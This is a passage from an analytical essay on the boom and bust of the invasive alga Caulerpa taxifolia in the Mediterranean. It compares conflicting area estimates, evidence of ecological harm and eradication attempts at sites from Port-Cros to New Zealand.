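*Standardization proposal for the mapping of Caulerpa taxifolia expansion in the Mediterranean* (de Vaugelas, Meinesz and colleagues, 1999) set out rules to make maps from different countries comparable. For a small infestation, divers measure each colony and add up the areas to get the cover. The affected area is the area inside the smallest convex polygon (an outline without dents) that encloses every colony. In the paper's worked example, five colonies cover 135 square metres, and the affected area is 431 square metres. If the outline encloses more than ten hectares, divers can no longer trace it, so mappers have to estimate the affected area. They may count the whole coast from one cape to the next, and a single fragment at a depth of 25 metres is enough for them to count the entire band between 20 and 30 metres deep.

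An outline like this is useful for planning because fragments can settle on any suitable seabed inside it. But it can greatly overstate the damage. At Carlsbad, the affected area was about 400 times the area of the colonies.

De Vaugelas and colleagues put the affected area at more than 4,600 hectares in five countries at the end of 1997. Meinesz's timeline gives 5,000 hectares for the year before, so the margin of error was at least several hundred hectares. Estimates for the next few years diverged further. GIS Posidonie gave 8,000 to 10,000 hectares in 2000, and biologists in Nice soon gave more than 13,100. *A tale of two invaders*, by Montefalcone, Morri and colleagues, quotes 30,000 hectares for 2002. For 2009, two papers by Barcelo, Cottalorda and colleagues cite the same survey by Meinesz's laboratory but give different totals. *Deux décennies d'amélioration des techniques de recherche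 et de contrôle* (2013) gives more than 17,000 hectares in seven countries, about half of it in France, while *Définition d'une politique et d'une stratégie globale de gestion concertées* (2016) gives at least 16,000.

Jaubert and Chisholm, who had earlier proposed that the alga was a form of *C. mexicana*, worked with a team to map its cover along the south coast of France. They used an airborne sensor that records several separate bands of colour, and sent divers to check the maps. Their survey, published in 2003, covered 44% of the area that the alga had reportedly colonised there, down to a depth of 20 metres. The team concluded that earlier reports had overestimated the alga's cover at least tenfold. They also thought that it had probably grown exponentially only near sewage outfalls and storm drains, where native species were already under stress.

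The aerial survey could not count alga below its depth limit. The carpet at Monaco already reached 35 metres down in 1989, and *Deep-water dispersal of the tropical alga Caulerpa-taxifolia introduced into the Mediterranean* (Belsher and Meinesz, 1995) reported sightings from a French navy submarine at 35 to 100 metres. Jaubert and Ducrot's employer is another reason for care. *Follow up of the spread of the green alga, Caulerpa taxifolia*, an earlier paper by the two men and colleagues using similar methods, gives the Centre Scientifique de Monaco as the address of both, and the principality had an interest in a small estimate. But Jaubert also had an address at the University of Nice, where Meinesz worked, and he and Ducrot had co-authored the study that refuted their own theory about *C. mexicana*.

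The best reply to the survey is that Meinesz's group had not presented its large totals as the area the alga fully covered. In *Modifications des communautés algales méditerranéennes en présence de l'algue envahissante Caulerpa taxifolia*, Verlaque and Fritayre cite the group's count for the summer of 1992 as several hundred hectares, only 40 of them heavily colonised. The early reports therefore showed a roughly tenfold gap between the total area and the heavily colonised area, but a reader who saw only the larger number could easily picture thousands of hectares of continuous growth.

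### What happened to native species

Verlaque and Fritayre also produced some of the clearest evidence of harm to native seaweeds. In 1992 they compared two rocky sites close together. The alga had completely covered one, on the east side of Cap Martin, but was still scarce at the other, in the bay of Roquebrune. Between March and December they collected everything growing on 26 patches of rock, each 400 square centimetres and six or ten metres down, and sorted it into 216 kinds and life stages of seaweed.

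The invaded patches had 25 to 55% fewer kinds of seaweed. The loss was nearly 75% if we leave out scraps and seedlings that took up almost no space. For most of the year, the native seaweeds in these patches weighed at least 85% less than those at Roquebrune, and the difference narrowed only in winter, when the Caulerpa was thinnest. Bushy and thread-like seaweeds disappeared first, while those that form crusts on the rock lasted longest.

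The study had one invaded site, one comparison site and no records from before the invasion, so the two places may always have differed somewhat. Sand probably scoured the deeper part of the Roquebrune site in autumn, and the researchers counted two recently introduced red seaweeds as natives. None of this easily explains losses of 85% and more on rock completely covered by the alga. Verlaque and Fritayre noticed that the alga had little effect on its neighbours while it was still sparse. Serious harm to seaweeds was therefore associated with dense cover, which most of the affected area did not have.

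The evidence on *Posidonia*, the seagrass at the centre of the French alarm, is more mixed. *Alterations of the structure of Posidonia oceanica beds*, by Molenaar, Meinesz and Thibaut, reports on two meadows followed from 1995 to 2005. The team fixed 20 25-centimetre-square frames in a meadow at the tip of Cap Martin that the alga had just reached, and another 20 at Cap d'Antibes, where it never appeared. Both meadows were six metres down and had a normal density of shoots. In most summers the team estimated the alga's cover and counted the seagrass shoots.

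At Cap Martin the alga's cover rose from 4% in 1995 to 93% in 2000. The seagrass there held up until 1999, then fell within a year from 636 shoots per square metre to 143, a loss of 78%. But seagrass also fell by 43% at Cap d'Antibes, from 488 shoots to 278, where there was no alga. The researchers suspect the unusually hot summer of 1999, which coincided with mass deaths of invertebrates in the region.

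Later shoot densities are better evidence that the alga did harm. Between 2003 and 2005 Cap d'Antibes had 359 to 419 shoots per square metre, most of the way back to its old density. Cap Martin stayed between 136 and 167, even though the alga's cover there had dropped sharply in 2001 and remained between 10 and 22%. By 2005 the Cap Martin frames had lost the upright shoots that dominate an undisturbed meadow and contained only the horizontal shoots that the seagrass uses to recolonise open ground. Horizontal shoots grow 0.4 to 7.4 centimetres a year, so they take about 14 to 250 years to cross one metre.

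The alga had not replaced the seagrass, but it may well have made a bad year worse and kept the meadow from recovering. The study cannot show that the alga was responsible, because it had only one site of each kind, with frames covering little more than a square metre at each.

Jaubert, Chisholm and colleagues (1999), in *No deleterious alterations in Posidonia beds in the Bay of Menton (France)*, seem to contradict this. They used aerial images and dives to look for changes in the seagrass beds next to Cap Martin, and found no decrease after eight years of contact with the alga. One bed on the east side of the cape, where the alga had arrived first, had become more continuous. Further into the bay, clear strips separated tufts of seagrass from the alga.

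The two results can be reconciled. The Menton study appeared before the losses of 2000, and until 1999 Molenaar and colleagues had found no significant loss either. Aerial images also show the outline of a bed much better than the number of shoots inside it, and a meadow can thin considerably before its outline changes. Together the results suggest that the alga damaged some meadows where it grew densely but did not destroy seagrass along whole stretches of coast. The aerial survey of 2003 supports this, since it found no substantial effect on the area of *Posidonia*.

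There is less evidence about fish. In a study near Menton, included in the workshop proceedings edited by Gravez and colleagues, Harmelin-Vivien and three co-workers attribute changes in the fish community to the alga. But fish can move between bays, so a change at one site need not mean fewer fish along the coast. Catch records would be better evidence, and only they could settle the disagreement between the Menton fishermen and the fisheries minister.

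### The collapse

Around 2000 the alga began to disappear from places where it had been thickest. Molenaar and colleagues report that it declined sharply in 1999 in the harbour at Villefranche, between Nice and Monaco, and had gone completely by 2002 from the harbour at Saint-Cyprien, near the Spanish border. In 2001 Cap Martin became the first place on the open coast to lose most of its alga. A similar decline occurred in the northern Adriatic in 2000 and 2001, six years after the alga arrived there.

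These were still exceptions, and Meinesz, Javel and colleagues (2003) recorded a strong advance over the whole of 2002. The general slowdown came between 2003 and 2005, according to Barcelo and colleagues (2016), and the alga then thinned out at most invaded sites and vanished from some.

The most detailed regional figures come from Liguria, the Italian region next to the French border. Montefalcone and colleagues gathered reports from 23 places along its 300 kilometres of coast and sorted them into four periods. From 2001, divers also estimated cover along measured lines on the seabed at 15 of these places. The table compares the aquarium strain with *Caulerpa cylindracea*, a related Australian alga that was invading the same coast. The researchers report only some of the areas, and those marked "calculated" are derived from their growth rates.

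| Period | *C. taxifolia*, affected area | Its mean cover where present | *C. cylindracea*, affected area | Its mean cover where present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1993 | 135 ha (calculated) | Little data | None | None |
| 1994–2000 | About 8,600 ha | Little data | 440 ha (calculated) | Little data |
| 2001–2008 | 1,800 ha (calculated) | 24% | 6,700 ha (calculated) | 23% |
| 2009–2013 | At most 150 ha | 3% | About 12,500 ha | 30% |

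The hectare figures are rough. Where a report gave only a size class, the researchers entered a low value for that class, such as 2,000 hectares for anything larger than 2,000. A peak of 8,600 hectares in Liguria alone is also hard to reconcile with GIS Posidonie's total for all six countries in 2000. Even if the peak was only half as high, a fall to 150 hectares would still be a loss of more than 96%, and the divers' estimates of cover also fell steeply.

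The invasion was a boom and bust, a rapid expansion followed by a collapse that people did not cause. People in Liguria had removed only small stands at Varazze and Chiavari, both well east of the main invasion.

The French totals barely show the collapse. Molenaar and colleagues give 8,687 hectares for the end of 2005, and the 2013 paper by Barcelo and colleagues gives 8,610 hectares from a survey that ended in 2010, although the alga had thinned out along most of that coast between those dates. Most likely, the totals include places where the alga had already mostly disappeared. An affected area can also stay the same size when nearly all the alga inside it dies, as long as a few plants survive at the edges.

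### The growth forecast that failed

In 1995, Boudouresque, Meinesz and two co-authors suggested that the alga's area was growing sixfold every year. Montefalcone and colleagues later found an annual growth factor of only 1.63 in Liguria during the expansion, followed by factors of 0.81 and 0.65 as the alga declined.

They print the wrong formula for the growth factor, (*A*₂/*A*₁) × e^(1/*y*), where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the areas in two periods and *y* is the number of years between the middles of those periods. With that formula, factors of 0.81 and 0.65 would reduce 8,600 hectares to about 3,400, far above 150. The usual formula, (*A*₂/*A*₁)^(1/*y*), gives about 108. They almost certainly used something close to the usual formula and misprinted it.

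The 1.63 also understates how fast the alga grew at its peak. The average is measured from 1988, the middle of the first period, but the alga did not reach Liguria until 1992, so it includes several years when there was no alga there. If the 135 hectares are a fair figure for 1993 and the 8,600 for 1997, the area grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which is still less than half the forecast.

Sixfold growth a year reasonably described a few young colonies, but nobody should have expected it to last. Over the eight and a half years between the middles of the first two periods, it would have multiplied the area of Liguria's alga four million times, enough to cover the whole Mediterranean twice. A patch's percentage growth slows even if its edge keeps spreading at a constant speed. Its area quadruples between the end of the first year and the end of the second, but grows by only 44% between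 the fifth and the sixth. New colonies from fragments can keep the overall rate up for longer, until suitable seabed within reach of boats and currents starts to run out.

A shortage of space would explain why growth slowed. It would not explain why the alga then died back on seabed it already held.

### Why did it die back?

Nobody has established the cause, and each of the proposed explanations has a problem.

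Cold probably explains some local losses of this tropical alga, but not its general decline. Verlaque and Fritayre report that it vanished from the lagoon of Le Brusc, near Toulon, when the water fell below 6 °C. Montefalcone and colleagues report that the decline was greatest in the coldest, northernmost parts of the sea, and Molenaar and colleagues think a cold spell could have killed the alga at Cap Martin in 2001. But low temperatures did not cause the collapse in the northern Adriatic, and the alga also declined in Sicily and Tunisia, where winters are milder. It had also survived more than fifteen winters off Monaco.

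Heat is an even less likely cause of the decline. The alga grows better in warm water, and its cover at Cap Martin peaked in the summer of 2000, after the hot summer of 1999.

In Villefranche harbour, the decline coincided with a bloom of native sea slugs that feed slowly on the alga. A large enough bloom might control the alga in a sheltered harbour, but the other French collapses had no such bloom in common.

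*C. cylindracea* may have crowded out the aquarium strain, but Montefalcone and colleagues found no evidence that it did. It tends to win when the two compete, and by 2005 it was more abundant than the aquarium strain around Gallinara Island in Liguria, despite having arrived later. However, it may have moved into space that was already opening up.

The only common factor Molenaar and colleagues could find in the French collapses was that the alga had been there for years and had reached its maximum density. Perhaps dense stands use up something they need or build up parasites. But this pattern would appear whatever the cause, because people notice a collapse only where the alga was abundant.

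Meinesz now suspects that booms followed by sudden declines are a trait of the whole genus. *C. prolifera*, the common native species, has been known at Villefranche since 1912. It grew very thickly there in the 1920s and 1950s and had almost disappeared by 1967. Divers found dense colonies in the same small areas in 1994, but nobody has seen it in the bay since 2004. Montefalcone and colleagues describe similar waves on a larger scale, with expansion from 1920 to 1960, decline until about 1980, and another expansion until 2006.

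These records make a collapse less surprising, but they don't show what causes one. Meinesz's main argument against a local cause such as temperature is that *C. taxifolia* declined in every invaded region at the same time, between 2004 and 2010. But some losses came earlier, between 1999 and 2002, at Cap Martin and Saint-Cyprien and in the Adriatic. Still, the colonies descended from the Monaco patch are clones, so they would share any weakness to disease or ageing. Such a weakness could make them decline within a few years of each other, although nobody has identified one.

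It is also unclear whether the collapse is permanent. Montefalcone and colleagues treat it as a true boom and bust. In a 2016 paper, Barcelo and colleagues prefer a model in which an invader's population keeps fluctuating, and they saw no sign that the alga would disappear for good. From 2011 it was growing back at some sites in France and Monaco. Several hectares appeared at a busy anchorage off Ramatuelle, near Saint-Tropez, and in 2015 divers mapped more than a hectare off one beach on the island of Porquerolles.

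Some of the alga may survive where divers cannot see it. At Port-Cros, divers cleared a small group of colonies in October 2009 and some regrowth a year later. Three careful surveys in 2011 and 2012 found none, but in October 2012 about ten new shoots came up in exactly the same spot. The 2013 paper by Barcelo and colleagues concludes that pieces of rhizoid had probably survived in the sediment below the reach of the copper treatment and the divers, who dug out the top ten centimetres. A bay where the alga seems to have died out may hold similar remnants.

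### The invader that drew less attention

*C. cylindracea* comes from south-western Australia. It was found off Libya in 1990 and had reached the coasts of 12 Mediterranean countries by 2008. For years biologists called it a variety of *C. racemosa* and thought it had come from the Red Sea through the Suez Canal, a theory that was also wrong for *C. taxifolia*.

In several ways it is the stronger invader of the two. It tolerates cold better, grows from the shallows down to 90 metres, and reproduces sexually as well as from runners and fragments. Montefalcone and colleagues think sexual reproduction makes it impossible to contain by removal, since new plants would settle even if every visible one were cleared. By 2002 Meinesz's laboratory had reported that it spread clearly faster than the aquarium strain.

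*C. cylindracea* reached Genoa in 1996. By 2009 to 2013 it affected about 12,500 hectares of Liguria, nearly one and a half times the aquarium strain's peak, and it was still spreading. Five places with more than 2,000 hectares each account for at least 10,000 of that total, so this figure is no more precise than the others. In experiments the alga has harmed native seabed communities, and its thick mats can bury them. Montefalcone and colleagues borrow a rule of thumb that an invader starts to affect how an ecosystem works once it makes up about 10% of that ecosystem. *C. cylindracea* had passed that level everywhere it grew in Liguria, while the aquarium strain had dropped below it, to 3% cover.

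Yet *C. cylindracea* never became famous. Researchers mapped the aquarium strain regularly from its first years, but they often recorded only that *C. cylindracea* was present, and there is no precise estimate of its total area. The aquarium strain understandably drew more attention because it came first, could be blamed on a museum, had a striking nickname, and was already the subject of a research programme when the other alga arrived. But attention was a poor guide to which invasion would grow larger.

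### Villefranche in 2025

Both invaders reached the Bay of Villefranche. The aquarium strain arrived in 1992 and affected nearly 176 hectares by 2004. *C. cylindracea* arrived in 1999 and in places grew up to a kilometre of runners per square metre of mud. In June and July 2025, Meinesz and a colleague snorkelled along the bay and found a few scattered plants of the aquarium strain and a single plant of *C. cylindracea* along six kilometres of seabed. *C. cylindracea* has also declined in parts of Andalusia, so the growth that Montefalcone and colleagues recorded up to 2013 may have been temporary, like the aquarium strain's.

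The aquarium strain has not gone from the Mediterranean, and is still spreading on the Turkish coast of the Aegean, around Izmir and Dikili.

On the same dives, biologists also found *C. taxifolia* var. *distichophylla*, a thinner and more fragile Western Australian relative of the aquarium strain. It had first been recorded in the Mediterranean off Syria in 2003 and had since reached countries including Turkey, Greece, Italy, Tunisia and Spain, but the nearest earlier record was more than 500 kilometres from this site. At Villefranche it formed about a hundred colonies, scattered along 600 metres of shore in less than five metres of water. None was larger than a tenth of a square metre, so together they covered at most about ten square metres, roughly the area of the colony near Toulon in 1990. The new variety had already survived at least one winter at around 13 °C.

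A boat's anchor probably brought the alga to the bay, where more than 400 pleasure boats anchor on some summer days. Because so many small plants were scattered so widely, Meinesz suspects that there is an undiscovered larger colony nearby and that this alga reproduces sexually. He drew the same conclusion from a similar pattern at Monaco in 1991, and he was wrong. Nobody has yet seen this variety reproduce sexually in the Mediterranean. He also thinks it may multiply quickly and then crash, as the other species in the bay have done.

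### Was the early alarm wrong?

When Meinesz and Hesse raised the alarm in 1991, they knew that the alga survived the winter, grew on rock, sand and mud, had almost no grazers and was spreading fast. They could reasonably predict that it would reach much more of the coast, and it later reached seven countries. They were also right that it could smother native species where it grew thickly, as observations on the rocks at Cap Martin confirmed a year later.

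The warnings overstated the invasion's scale and duration. The alga did not keep growing at its early rate, it never formed a continuous carpet over most of the affected area, and dense *Posidonia* meadows mostly survived. Some of this was foreseeable. Verlaque and Fritayre wrote in 1994 that nobody could predict how far the alga would spread, and that exponential growth by an introduced species normally levels off, though this can take decades or even over a century. Meinesz had published a history of *C. prolifera* on the French coast in 1973, including its near disappearance from Villefranche, so he had good reason to know that a *Caulerpa* boom could end.

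None of that would have justified leaving the alga alone in 1990. *C. prolifera*, a native species with a long history in the bay, had thrived for about forty years before it declined. Nobody could have said whether a newcomer would follow the same course, or when. At Cap Martin the wait was about ten years, and the seagrass in the frames had still not recovered four years after that. Pulling up a patch of a few square metres took only a day or two of diving, so it was worth doing even if a natural collapse seemed quite likely.

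The case for expensive measures on a whole coast was weaker, and a more careful forecast would have mattered in deciding on them. A credible chance that the alga would decline by itself was a reason to concentrate on small new colonies and valuable sites and leave the largest beds alone, which is roughly what the French plan of 1998 did. But the ministry could not have known that a collapse was coming, and the later decline does not show that it had judged the risk well. Expecting *C. cylindracea* to collapse as *C. taxifolia* did would have been wrong in Liguria in 2013 but right at Villefranche by 2025.

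## What happened in other Caulerpa outbreaks?

The Monaco and Carlsbad outbreaks differed in how fast people responded, but also in how large the infestation was, how sheltered the site was, how many boats passed through and how much money was available. We cannot tell from two cases which of these differences mattered. People have tried to remove *Caulerpa* from more than a dozen other places, and several of the results do not fit the simple pattern that slow responses fail and fast ones succeed.

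### Port-Cros and its neighbours

Port-Cros is an island eight kilometres off the French coast near Hyères, and a national park manages the 1,380 hectares of sea around it. The surrounding water is nearly 50 metres deep, so fragments can reach the island only on boats, fishing gear or divers' equipment. Park staff began checking the anchorages in 1992, before any of the alga had been found there. In 1994 divers found two square metres of the alga in the bay of Port-Man and removed it. It never grew back on that spot, as Cottalorda, Barcelo and colleagues (2010) report in *Le Parc national de Port-Cros*.

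New fragments kept arriving, because more than a hundred boats a day anchor at Port-Man in summer and the bay has no mooring buoys. By the early 2000s the bay held up to a hundred colonies. They were scattered over a hectare but covered only some tens of square metres, according to Barcelo, Cottalorda and colleagues (2016), in *Définition d'une politique et d'une stratégie globale de gestion concertées du chlorobionte*. In 2006 divers spent four days criss-crossing hundreds of square metres of seabed where new shoots, some under a centimetre long, were growing.

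The park's method depends on volunteers. Every October, 30 to 60 experienced amateur divers search the main anchorages for three to five days. They swim in lines, five metres apart and about two metres above the bottom, and mark each colony with a rod and a float. Professional divers then remove the colonies. On soft ground, for patches of up to two or three square metres, one diver saws out the top six to ten centimetres of seabed with a bread knife while another holds a fine-mesh bag. For larger or deeper patches, and on rock, they cover the alga for three hours with a cloth containing copper sulphate. The copper kills every seaweed under the cloth, but the native ones return within six months.

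In 2007 the park added a one-day visit in June, when eight to ten professionals look for regrowth before the summer boats can break it up and spread it. Cottalorda and colleagues credit these visits with stopping dozens of new outbreaks, and by October 2008 divers found only about ten fragments in the bay. In 2012 the alga grew back on a spot where three careful surveys had found none. *Deux décennies d'amélioration des techniques de recherche et de contrôle du Chlorobionte* (Barcelo, Cottalorda and colleagues, 2013) then advised rechecking every treated spot for at least two to four years. Divers saw none of the alga from 2013 to 2015.

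Three years without a find would have met California's rule for declaring eradication, but the searches were much less thorough than those at Agua Hedionda. The autumn 2015 search covered about 20 hectares, less than 2% of the park's original waters. It sensibly concentrated on places where boats anchor, but it could easily have missed a colony elsewhere.

The work at Port-Cros is cheap. Cottalorda and colleagues put its annual budget at about €13,000, including some work on the neighbouring island of Porquerolles, and the true cost at three to five times that once unpaid labour and the park's overheads are counted. If that was typical of all 22 seasons from 1994 to 2015, the total was €0.9 million to €1.4 million. California spent several times as much but could stop, whereas Port-Cros has to keep searching for as long as boats arrive from infested anchorages.

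A response can be slow even when the manager is willing to act. After the October 2006 search, the park decided to close the infested part of Port-Man to anchoring. Fishermen, divers and residents all agreed, yet the approvals and the contract for the buoys took more than eight months. By then the divers who searched in June had found no regrowth, and the park dropped the plan.

Porquerolles fared much worse. Divers found the alga there in 1995, but the park didn't begin work at sea around the island until 2004. By then the infestation was too large to clear, so the park tried to protect only a few valuable sites. By 2015 it had given up treating two of them, and divers were finding dozens of fragments in the third, a no-fishing zone in the south-east. The nine-year delay must have contributed, although Porquerolles would have been harder to protect anyway. It is closer to the mainland, its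 seabed is shallower and flatter, more boats visit, and the authorities there allowed a type of trawling that drags fragments along.

On the mainland nearby, the town of Le Pradet did better after a slow start. Its council knew of the alga in the bay of La Garonne from 2001 and has organised a yearly search and removal since 2004, as Pironneau and Ringwald (2015) describe in *Résultats de la campagne d'octobre 2014 de recherche et d'éradication du Chlorobionte*. In 2015 about a dozen divers worked there for four days and found only two small areas to remove. At La Londe-les-Maures, a council employee who looks after a three-hectare underwater trail found patches of less than a square metre in 2011 and 2014. Removing them seems to have worked both times, though the second removal had been monitored for only a year.

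Cottalorda and colleagues saw no point in removing *C. cylindracea*, which reached Port-Cros in 2001 and also spreads by eggs. It has since grown across much of Port-Man, where it makes *C. taxifolia* harder to spot. It also discourages some volunteers, who wonder why they are pulling up one alga while a similar one grows all around it.

### Liguria, Saint-Cyprien and Majorca

The smallest of these infestations, near the port of Chiavari in eastern Liguria, was one of the hardest to remove. In January 1998 three divers cleaned 2.2 square metres of the alga off rocks there, and in May they removed a few more small fronds. By September it covered 2.2 square metres again. In a report in the proceedings edited by Gravez and colleagues, the regional government and the University of Genoa concluded that clearing rough rock by hand is almost impossible, because pieces survive in the crevices. By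 the summer of 2000 the alga's known range in Liguria ended at Varazze, well to the west, so the Chiavari patch may have disappeared by then, either through further removal or on its own.

Montefalcone and colleagues say people removed a small stand in one other place, Varazze. The alga was still in the harbour there in September 1998, when divers mapped it by density, and in 2000, so any removal before then had failed or been incomplete.

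The harbour at Saint-Cyprien, near the Spanish border, had a patch of five square metres in 1991. By January 1995 it had passed 900 square metres, according to the Catalan weekly El Temps (1995). The patch had grown roughly four- to sixfold a year, so any attempts at removal had made little difference. The alga had vanished from the harbour by 2002, apparently as part of the general decline.

The authorities in Majorca acted fairly quickly. Divers found the alga in 1992, and by January 1994 Spanish biologists were presenting the methods and results of a removal at Cala d'Or. A year later El Temps wrote that the Balearic government had checked the 200-square-metre patch there and that what remained in the islands was under control. This was premature, as the alga turned up in 1995 at Porto Petro, also on Majorca's southern coast, and by the end of 1997 it affected 30 hectares at the two sites.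 Ballesteros and two co-workers report in the volume edited by Gravez and colleagues that several eradication missions had failed.

The same researchers found that the failure had done little visible harm at Porto Petro. In October 1998 they laid 180 small frames across a shallow, very sheltered part of the bay. The dry weight of *C. taxifolia* averaged 2.1 grams per square metre, compared with 200 to 800 grams at other Mediterranean sites. The native *C. prolifera* weighed ten times as much and showed no sign of being displaced. The researchers could not explain why both species grew so poorly, but suspected that the shallow water became too hot in summer.

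### Three attempts in Croatia

Croatia tried to remove the alga from all three of its known sites. Žuljević and Antolić, of the Institute of Oceanography and Fisheries in Split, describe two of these attempts in the same proceedings.

The fast response was in the Barbat Channel, between the islands of Rab and Dolin. Local divers reported about 20 square metres of the alga in September 1996, a year or so after its probable arrival, and the town of Rab paid a diving club to remove it between 5 and 14 October. One diver loosened each cluster of rhizoids with a fork while two others carried the bags and checked the work. They also removed any stones the alga was attached to. Searches up to 1.5 kilometres away found nothing for the next fifteen months, and Žuljević and Antolić presented the case as a successful eradication. But although the patch was small and the response came within five weeks,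 the channel did not stay clear. In 2001, divers found the larger colony nearby, which may have grown from a fragment that everyone had missed or from one that a boat brought later.

At Stari Grad, on the island of Hvar, the response came three years after divers first saw the alga in 1994. By the autumn of 1997 it covered 36,100 square metres of the bay. Eight divers had fifteen days and 202 hours of diving time, so they did not try to clear it all. They removed five small outlying colonies and worked on the edge of the main one, hoping to stop it spreading towards the port.

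The divers covered 512 square metres with thin black plastic, held down by nails and stones, and cleared another 250 square metres by hand or with a suction pump. Under the plastic the alga disappeared within three months. They used no chlorine, which supports the suspicion that the sheets at Carlsbad might have been enough by themselves. Clearing by hand was less effective. A one-square-metre colony removed only by hand measured 1.5 square metres a year later. A group of about 50 scattered plants was back to about 50. Another colony, treated partly with plastic and partly by hand, had shrunk from 42 square metres to 9.5.

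These efforts did not save the bay. In September 1998, strong winds carried large numbers of fragments from the main colony into the area the divers had been protecting, and Žuljević and Antolić thought the alga was now probably beyond control. Clearing the edge of a colony can slow its creeping growth, but the untreated centre still sheds fragments.

Malinska, on the island of Krk, is an intermediate case. NEMESIS's *Caulerpa taxifolia (invasive genotype)* dates the alga there to 1994. The team that worked to clear the harbour in 1996 and 1997 therefore started about two years late, and it only partly succeeded.

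Of two published judgements on the Mediterranean removals, one is too optimistic and the other too pessimistic. GIS Posidonie claimed in 2000 that control had succeeded wherever someone adopted a strategy for it, but this was not true of Majorca. According to IUCN MedMIS, a database of invasive species for managers of marine protected areas, the methods' variable and limited results have prevented any permanent control programme, but Port-Cros had been running one since 1994.

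### Australia and Japan

People first noticed the alga in New South Wales in 2000, the same year as in California. By 2017 it was growing in 13 estuaries, according to *Microbial communities in marine sediments modify success of an invasive macrophyte* (Gribben, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017). The state treated it mainly with coarse sea salt, which crews spread over the alga at about 50 kilograms per square metre. The salt creates a strong brine at the seabed and draws water out of the plant.

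The Global Invasive Species Database describes salting as moderately successful. Salting eradicated the alga from almost 5,200 square metres at one site, about five times the area of the colonies at Carlsbad, but only thinned it over 3,000 square metres at another. Treating the larger area at the stated dose would take about 260 tonnes of salt. The method had worked only on soft seabed in less than six metres of water, and the researchers who tested it recommended using it in the cooler months, when the alga dies back naturally. Salt could clear individual beds but not a whole coast where boats and currents kept moving fragments between beds and estuaries.

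Gribben and colleagues found another reason why the alga may easily reinvade cleared ground. They collected mud from beds of *C. taxifolia* and of a native seagrass, *Zostera capricorni*, in a bay on the New South Wales coast. They sterilised half of each in an autoclave and planted twelve fragments of the alga in each kind of mud. In mud from the alga's own beds, fragments grew to three times the weight when the microbes were alive as when the mud had been sterilised. In seagrass mud, live microbes reduced the fragments' weight by more than half. The team controlled for the effect of heating on dead plant matter, but took all its mud from one area, and nobody has tested whether cleared beds in the sea behave in the same way. If they do, removing the alga leaves mud that helps new fragments grow, at least for a while, and replanting seagrass might help to keep the alga out.

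South Australia used a more drastic method at one site. In 2002 the alga turned up in Adelaide, in West Lakes, an artificial saltwater lake surrounded by housing, and in the neighbouring Port River. Engineers can control the lake's water flow, so in 2003 the state was able to fill it with fresh water. This killed the alga, along with much of the lake's other marine life. The Global Invasive Species Database puts the cost of eradication in the state at 6 to 8 million Australian dollars, similar to what California spent. The same method was not possible in the Port River, which is tidal, and the alga has persisted there.

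In Japan the alga escaped from an aquarium into the sea and died in the winter cold without any treatment. The staff at Monaco had hoped for the same outcome in 1984, but their coast was not cold enough.

### Newport, San Diego and New Zealand

*C. prolifera*, which is native to the Mediterranean, has invaded California. In spring 2021 it was growing over about 90 square metres at China Cove, near the entrance to Newport Bay. SCCAT, the team behind the Carlsbad eradication, still existed and drew up the two-phase *Newport Caulerpa Rapid Response Eradication Plan* (2021). The first phase consists of intensive surveys, containment and an initial removal. The second consists of follow-up work and monitoring, because clearing the known patches would not show that the alga was gone.

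In July three divers sucked up the alga through a hose, and the crew filtered the water before returning it to the harbour. SCCAT had rejected suction at Carlsbad, where the mats were more than ten times as large and grew among eelgrass. The removal at Newport took only days, but it started about three months after the find. Although the team was experienced and the patch was smaller, the first treatment came no sooner after discovery than it had in 2000.

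The same species turned up in San Diego Bay in 2023. The state's 2001 ban did not cover it, but that year the legislature extended the ban to the whole genus, as Susan Williams had recommended two decades earlier. In August 2024, the San Diego Reader reported that agencies and contractors were still trying to remove the alga, and that it was hard to interest people in something small and underwater at the only stage when it could still be removed.

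In the Azores, another relative, *C. webbiana*, spread within a few years from small patches on a harbour breakwater to more than 9,900 square metres, at depths of 5 to 50 metres. A programme to control or eradicate it began only in early 2009. By then it covered about nine times the area that *C. taxifolia* had covered at Carlsbad, and some of it was too deep for long dives.

New Zealand has the largest recent outbreak. In July 2021 people found two closely related species, *C. brachypus* and *C. parvifolia*, at Great Barrier Island, north-east of Auckland. New Zealanders usually call both "exotic caulerpa". That September the government restricted anchoring and fishing in the infested bays, a measure that Meinesz and others had wanted at Monaco in 1991. But the algae were already well established, and surveys later found them at other islands and on the mainland coast of Northland.

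The sea now moves large amounts of exotic caulerpa. In April 2025 Cyclone Tam threw it onto Northland beaches, and volunteers carried it above the high-tide line before the waves could wash it back out. Boating New Zealand reports that Biosecurity New Zealand, the responsible government agency, then gave one of the organisers 20,000 New Zealand dollars for nets, bins and bleach stations to speed up the next clean-up. Divers have also removed beds with suction equipment. These efforts may protect particular bays, but as of 2025 the invasion was still spreading and New Zealand was working to slow it.

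### The cases side by side

The table compares Carlsbad with attempts that have a reasonably clear result. The delay runs from the first recognised find to the first removal.

| Site and year found | Size when treated | Delay | Setting and main method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsbad, 2000 | 1,047 m² | About two weeks | Lagoon; sheets and chlorine | Eradicated |
| Port-Cros, 1994 | 2 m², later tens of m² | Under a year | Island anchorage; knife and copper | None seen 2013 to 2015, after many returns |
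| Le Pradet, 2001 | No figure | Three years | Bay; knife | Kept at a low level |
| Porquerolles, 1995 | Too large to clear | Nine years | Island coast; removal at chosen sites | Mostly lost |
| Chiavari, by 1998 | 2.2 m² | No figure | Rock; by hand | Full regrowth in eight months |
| Cala d'Or, 1992 | About 200 m² | At most 16 months | Cove; repeated removals | Failed |
| Barbat, 1996 | 20 m² | At most five weeks | Channel; by hand | New colony nearby by 2001 |
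| Malinska, 1994 | 1,300 m² | About two years | Harbour; suction | Harbour cleared, regrowth nearby |
| Stari Grad, 1994 | About 760 of 36,100 m² | Three years | Bay; plastic and by hand | Spread continued |
| West Lakes, 2002 | No figure | About a year | Enclosed lake; fresh water | Lake cleared, river still infested |

Small outbreaks were easier to remove, but removal still sometimes failed. Cottalorda and colleagues think their methods make sense only for areas below a few tens of square metres, and Barcelo and colleagues later put the limit at a few hundred. Carlsbad succeeded with an area well above both limits, on a much larger budget, while divers at Chiavari failed with an area the size of a double bed. The type of seabed probably explains much of that failure. Divers can cut out mud along with anything buried in it, or seal it under a sheet, but both are difficult on broken rock.

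The two clearest successes against large infestations were in enclosed water, which limits where fragments can go, allows treatments that would be useless in the open sea, and makes it possible to search the whole site. Malinska's harbour also offered some shelter, but clearing it was not enough because there were other colonies just outside.

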